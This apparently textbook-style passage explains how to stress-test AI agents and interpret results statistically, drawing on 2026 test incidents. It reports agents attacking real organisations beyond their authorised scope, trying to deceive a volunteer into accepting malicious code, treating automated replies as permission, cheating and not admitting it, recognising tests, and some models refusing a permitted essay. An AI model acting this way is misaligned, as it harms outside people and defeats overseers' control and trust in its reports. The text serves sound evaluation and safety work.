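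Gupta also tested individual faults and concluded that rate limits, in which a service refuses requests that come too fast, harmed performance most. The agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and 79 of 80 with timeouts, a difference too small to support a ranking.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under stress by its normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. As with the relative corruption error, a bad agent can score well if stress makes it no worse. Most models scored close to 1 for faults and changed formats, but their scores for changed wording varied much more, particularly on GAIA. A misread question on GAIA can lead to a completely different web search, whereas the airline tasks allow only a few actions, which limits the damage from a misunderstanding.

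It is hard to reword a question without changing the task. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a casual rewording of it already names Paris. This removes a step, so an agent's success on the reworded question is not evidence that it can handle casual language.

The high scores for faults are less reassuring than they look, because few injected faults reach the agent. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects faults into 20% of tool calls also retries each affected call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail in 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a fault reaches the agent in only about 2% of tool calls (0.2 × 0.105). In a task with ten calls, the agent has a 19% chance of meeting any fault, compared with 89% if every injected fault reached it. Nine in ten of the faults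 are also obvious errors, such as a timeout. The agent receives incomplete, garbled or empty data, which it might mistake for a valid reply, in about one call in 500.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only some of the conditions agents meet in real use. Neither benchmark tests heavy load directly or includes deliberate attacks, although Gekker and colleagues call for hostile inputs in their agenda. Rabanser and colleagues also say that existing benchmarks use tasks that last minutes, so they can't show whether small errors in an agent's notes build up over several days.

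### Eight successes in a row

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will often fail at least once in a short series. If the runs are independent, the chance that all *k* runs succeed is *pᵏ*, where *p* is the chance of success in one run. For eight runs:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

This matters to a shop because eight customers a day may bring the same kind of claim. But the 43% figure holds only if every task has the same 90% chance of success. The agent in the earlier example, which fails only on the tenth kind of complaint, also averages 90%, yet it succeeds eight times out of eight on the other nine kinds.

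The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 61% chance of completing fifty independent steps without an error. For an agent with a 10% error rate per step, noticing and correcting half its mistakes raises the chance of getting through eight steps from 43% to 66% (0.95⁸).

### Two faults that are harmless alone

Suppose the payment service pays a customer £40 but its confirmation gets lost. The agent checks the list of recent payments, finds the £40, and correctly tells the customer that the money is on its way. On another day, the list is five minutes out of date, which also does no harm because the confirmation arrives and the agent has no reason to check the list.

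If both faults happen at once, the agent gets no confirmation, sees no payment on the outdated list, and pays the £40 again. A tester who tries one fault at a time will miss this problem, because each safeguard prevents the second payment when the other fails.

A factorial design finds the problem by testing every combination. With 100 runs in each, the invented results might be:

| Double payments in 100 runs | List up to date | List out of date |
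|---|---|---|
| Confirmation arrives | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmation lost | 1 | 62 |

If the effects of the two faults only added up, the tester would expect about one double payment in the last cell. The other 61 happen because the faults interact. The fix is to give each refund a unique number and have the payment service reject a second payment with the same number. This works however out of date the list is.

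Each added stressor doubles the number of combinations. The six stressors in the first table, each either on or off, give 2⁶, or 64, combinations, and running each 100 times would take 6,400 conversations. A smaller plan would test normal conditions, each stressor alone and each of the 15 pairs. It would take 2,200 conversations but miss any failure that occurs only under three or more stressors at once. Gupta's grid of wordings and faults is also a factorial design, and publishing the result for each cell would let readers calculate the interaction.

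### Are extreme scenarios unrealistic?

A manager might object that the shop will never face 400 customers, an outdated payment list and a contradictory policy on the same afternoon. Lee and colleagues accept part of this objection, so they look for the most likely failures. In a driving simulator, another car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, so a search for any crash will find some that no driver could have avoided. Similarly, failing to read a receipt too blurred for any person to read is not a fault in the agent.

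Stress tests are usually defended as a way to find how a system fails, not to estimate how often it will fail. The test with two faults exposed a flaw in how the agent checks payments, and the shop can repair that flaw without knowing how rare the combination is. But by the same reasoning, testers can't present a failure rate from the test as the rate to expect in normal use. The 62% is the rate of double payments when both faults are present, not the share of all refunds that the shop will pay twice. The mean corruption error doesn't predict how often errors will occur in normal use either, because it gives all 15 kinds of damage equal weight, however rarely each appears in camera images.

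To estimate the real frequency, the shop would have to know how often the conditions occur together. Suppose it loses one confirmation in 1,000 and the list is out of date 0.5% of the time. If the two are unrelated, the shop will make a double payment about once in 320,000 refunds. But a single overloaded server could cause both. If the list is out of date in half the cases where a confirmation gets lost, the shop will make a double payment about once in 3,200 refunds, which is a hundred times as often.

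Rabanser and colleagues explain why such estimates are especially difficult for agents. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Calculating it requires a known pattern of use, but an agent may encounter web pages, tools and requests that nobody listed in advance.

The shop can still find out whether a failure under extreme conditions matters by repeating the test under milder ones. If the agent also pays twice when the list is only ten seconds out of date, which might happen every evening, the repair is urgent. If it pays twice only when the list is a day old, other repairs can probably come first.

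## What have these tests shown about recent AI systems, and how much do they prove?

Tests in 2025 and 2026 showed that the written rules for AI models contradict one another in places, and that some recent models attack systems outside the limits of their task. The tests are much weaker evidence of how often such attacks happen in ordinary use. Most of the tests with AI agents used difficult tasks and switched off the usual safeguards, and several ran in environments that did not work as the testers believed.

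### Conflicts between written principles

A developer may describe how its model should behave in a document called a model specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for situations in which the rules in such documents conflict. For example, if the shop's refund agent were told to assume that customers are honest and also to pay nothing without proof, those instructions would conflict when a customer had lost her receipt.

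The researchers started with 3,307 values that others had found in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three AI models write requests that force a choice between the two values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph without caveats telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs. They also wrote versions that pushed towards one value or the other, for a total of more than 410,000 scenarios. They kept about 300,000 that were different enough from each other.

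Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus, which was also one of the twelve, described a range of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). An automated process then gave every real answer a score on this scale. The measure of disagreement is the larger of the two standard deviations:

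disagreement = max(standard deviation of scores for value 1, standard deviation of scores for value 2)

A result of 1.5 or more counts as high and means that at least two models were three or more points apart. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models disagreed substantially.

Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one public at the time. Three AI judges voted on each answer, and the table counts an answer as a failure if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row covers 1,000 scenarios.

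| Scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most. If five models answer very differently and the judges reject every answer, the rules may not allow an acceptable one. The researchers found such contradictions. For example, OpenAI's rule to assume good intentions conflicts with its safety restrictions when a request could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose.

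A shared failure doesn't prove that the rules caused it, though, because the five models come from one company and may share a flaw from training. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, although the specification says models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues attribute the refusals to a tension between this rule and the rules on accuracy, but the models may have failed to follow a clear rule.

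The judges were also unreliable. One flagged 48.1% of the answers and the other two about 36%, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.42. Among the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% by majority vote, but in 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough. The study is therefore good evidence that the specification had ambiguous passages, but weak evidence of how many. An editor can still use the disputed cases to decide which rules to rewrite.

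### What zero failures can show

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested for a more serious problem, whether models would sabotage AI safety research. One kind of test checks whether a model continues sabotage that has already begun. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

How reassuring "never" is depends on the number of runs. If a model fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

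(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. With no failures in 300 runs, the upper bound is about 1%. An agent that passed all 300 runs could therefore still make ten mistakes a day at a shop with 1,000 claims a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs without a failure.

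The rule also assumes that every run adds fresh information. Suppose that the 300 runs are really ten scenarios repeated 30 times each. A common correction divides the number of runs by a factor that depends on *m*, the runs per scenario, and ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario:

effective number of runs = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 15%. If repeats of a scenario always gave the same result, the tester would have only ten independent observations. A tester with a fixed budget usually learns more about the overall failure rate from new scenarios than from more repeats, but still needs repeats to find out whether the agent is consistent.

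### The 122 runs with live internet access

AISI discovered in July 2026 that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. The test used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had disabled the cyber classifiers, which are filters developers use to block dangerous requests.

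AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

"Unsanctioned" needs some explanation because, according to OpenAI (2026), the instructions did not explicitly state how the agents could use the open internet. They did name the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear impossible to complete within its intended scope. AISI thinks the mistake contributed to the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, because an agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

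The software developer Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets, but AISI had not expected behaviour this severe. Even if Willison is right that the set-up made an attack likely, the test showed that the models' training did not prevent it.

The count of 19 gives an attempt to deceive a real person the same weight as a server that no outsider is known to have contacted. AISI also says the actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity, so the number of affected runs is a better starting point for a rate.

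### An interval for 10 out of 122

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 10/122, *n* is 122, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 4.5% to 14.4%. AISI gives the number of runs for the two models involved, so the same calculation is possible for each:

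| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval or bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to 7%, by the rule of three |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled rate of 8.2% does not describe any of the models well. It is below the interval for Mythos 5, and it depends on how many runs each model got. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, its rate would have produced about 26 affected runs. The five models without incidents averaged about nine runs each, too few to rule out a failure rate of one in four for any of them.

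The runs were not independent either. All of them used the same challenge on two ranges, so the interval doesn't apply to other tasks. Agents also influenced each other. One left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left public. An unlucky first run could therefore have led to more unlucky runs later. The true uncertainty is greater than the table shows, but AISI's report doesn't give enough detail to calculate how much greater.

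None of this weakens the finding that such behaviour is possible, because a single run is enough to show it. The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is large enough to justify a follow-up test with separate runs and correct prompts.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI next ran this kind of test in a simulation, where the agents could not reach live systems. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, again without cyber classifiers. The testers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people then install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.

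AISI then changed the instructions to restrict the agents to a list of local targets. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This suggests that the software should treat anything except an explicit yes as a no. The two older models never asked for permission, a difference that a test counting only completed attacks would have missed.

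The percentages are hard to assess without the number of runs. They could come from 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs per model. If the two models were equally likely to attack, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about once in 300 times. But the percentages could also come from 7 attacks in 24 runs of one model and 1 in 16 runs of the other, and such a gap would then arise by chance about once in 12 times. Testers should publish the counts.

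OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. The security company Socket quotes OpenAI's figures in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both results may be correct. OpenAI could have trained Astra to respect a clearly named target without removing its tendency to look for indirect routes. AISI's percentages cover only completed attacks, and Astra is more capable, so it may finish attacks that Sol would start and abandon. OpenAI also found Astra much less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in simulated office work. "Stays within its authorised scope" is therefore too broad a description of what either organisation measured.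 A buyer would have to ask which limits the tests covered and whether the model had any reason to cross them.

### When the test environment is not what the testers think

Several incidents in 2026 happened because an AI system could reach things its testers thought it couldn't. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and it has since counted four incidents. Anthropic says the same outside partner built all the tests involved. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

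OpenAI's models had a similar incident in tests run by Irregular. The models were supposed to find hidden information in a simulated environment, but the environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and a fictional target's name matched a real web address. OpenAI believes the model attacked the real website, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular paused the tests and told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. It is now writing a paper on how to contain such tests. Irregular staff also co-wrote the agenda *AI Security Priorities*, where they disclosed that more demand for testing could benefit the company.

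Adding this case to AISI's 19 actions would be misleading. In Irregular's test, the model attacked the target its instructions appeared to describe, but the testers were wrong about where that target was. In AISI's test, the internet connection was intentional, but the agents used it for purposes that nobody had approved. In the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of the environment themselves. METR's August 2026 investigation of that attack found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so they could not be treated as 1,200 independent runs.

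A tester should therefore measure how isolated the test environment is. Before the first run, an ordinary program can try to reach an outside address from inside the environment. During the test, separate software can record all network traffic. The report should include both the intended settings and the results of these checks.

A configuration mistake can change what a test result means even when it affects nobody outside the test. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. The agents had to gain control of one part of the network, this time without internet access. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.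 But a mistake in a router's settings had let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended.

The test therefore shows what these models can do after an attacker already has a foothold, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's other caveats, including that no security staff were watching, that one of Windows' own protections was off, and that the network was small and had no cloud services. The models' own safeguards were also off.

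Twelve successes in twelve attempts also don't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a success rate of only 78% would still have about a 5% chance of such a streak. *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, says that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the challenge in 5 hours and 18 minutes for $50. The median was 15.4 hours and $168, so the reported figures probably come from one fast run and understate the typical time and cost.

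### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* gives a different reason, that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models. Reuters' account is more specific because it concerns tests of the shelved model itself.

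The decision shows that a test of whether a model respects its limits can delay a commercial product. It doesn't establish how dangerous the model was. A company might stop a release after one alarming run or after a high failure rate across thousands of runs, and commercial reasons could also have contributed. Outsiders could judge the decision only if they knew the number of runs, the number of failures and the failure rate that OpenAI would have accepted.

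OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The Zero Energy result cannot show whether the new model is better at staying within its scope, because the test measures whether a model can break into a network it has permission to attack. AISI would have to repeat its supply-chain simulation with GPT-6.2 Astra to find out.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a simulation may behave more carefully than it would in real use, because it learned in training what testers reward, or less carefully, if it concludes that its actions have no real effects. AISI calls this the main limitation of its Astra results. It also affects the July runs, although their targets were real, because AISI can't yet say when the agent realized that it was acting on the real world.

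Hiding a test from an AI system is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. According to AISI, the agent identified AISI by name despite some countermeasures, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

The best reply is to make the test realistic and check whether the models can tell it is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test software whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. This check is a stronger safeguard than a tester's opinion that the test looks real. Some doubt remains, because a model might notice a clue during a task that it misses when comparing records afterwards, and the study lists recognition of tests as a limitation.

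Testers can't simply ask a model whether it recognised a test. AISI has studied a related behaviour, cheating, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives AISI's cheating figure for GPT-5.6 Sol as 12.6% of tests. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in its written reasoning. A model may leave as little evidence that it recognised a test.

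Testers can address this problem by varying the clues. They could run the same scenario 200 times with obvious signs of a simulation, such as invented company names, and 200 times with as few signs as possible. If the model attacks equally often in both sets of runs, recognizing the simulation probably has little effect on the result. If the rates differ, the report should give both, and the rate with fewer clues is the better guide to real use.

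### Safeguards switched off

AISI and Irregular ran their tests with some safeguards disabled or reduced. The public versions of the models have filters that should block many of the same actions, which is a reason not to apply the 29.2% to Astra's ordinary users. But testers have good reason to disable safeguards, because they want to know what would happen if an attacker got round them or a company ran the model internally without them. The gap between test and use is also smaller than usual for Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains that Anthropic offers the model only to invited organisations, and without the safety classifiers that the related public model has.

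A report would ideally give the failure rate with and without safeguards. The tester has to run the complete system to measure the rate with safeguards, because calculating it from the other rate may give the wrong answer. For example, if a filter stops 99% of attacks and the model completes an attack in 29.2% of runs without the filter, the calculated rate is about 0.3% (0.292 × 0.01). But the 99% probably comes from attacks that the filter's developers already knew about, and a capable agent that the filter blocks may try something else.

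### Chosen scenarios and faulty judges

Testers choose scenarios in which they expect problems. AISI drew on earlier incidents for its work on Astra, which is an efficient way to find known failures, but the resulting rate can't be used as an estimate for all tasks. Zhang and colleagues included a random sample for comparison. The share of scenarios in which every model failed was 1.1% in that sample, and without it, readers might have taken the study's other figure, 5.1%, as typical. Even the random sample came from scenarios written to cause conflicts. OpenAI came closer to everyday work when it tested Astra in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent.

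Testing milder versions of a scenario, as the previous section recommended for stress tests, would also help. None of these methods finds a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, a problem AISI calls "urgent and open".

A judge may flag harmless behaviour or miss an attack in a transcript of several thousand steps. After its incidents, Anthropic searched old transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is useful but limited evidence that the search works, because a method that missed half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time. Anthropic may also have designed the search with those four in mind.

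A tester can measure a judge's errors by planting known failures in the transcripts and having people check a random sample of the transcripts the judge passed. Where possible, the tester should also check the judge's verdicts against other records. AISI discovered its July incident because security software detected unusual data leaving its systems, and people and automated tools went through the transcripts only after that.

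### Updates after testing

A test result applies to the version tested. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and OpenAI replied, according to TRT Haber, that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. These may make it safer, but the published runs can't show by how much.

The practical approach is to repeat a small set of tests after every change, starting with those that earlier versions failed. OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. A short retest is enough to detect a large improvement. If Astra still completed supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of independent runs, the chance of seeing none in ten runs would be only about 3%. But AISI would need about 300 runs without a completed attack to show that an update had brought the rate below 1%.
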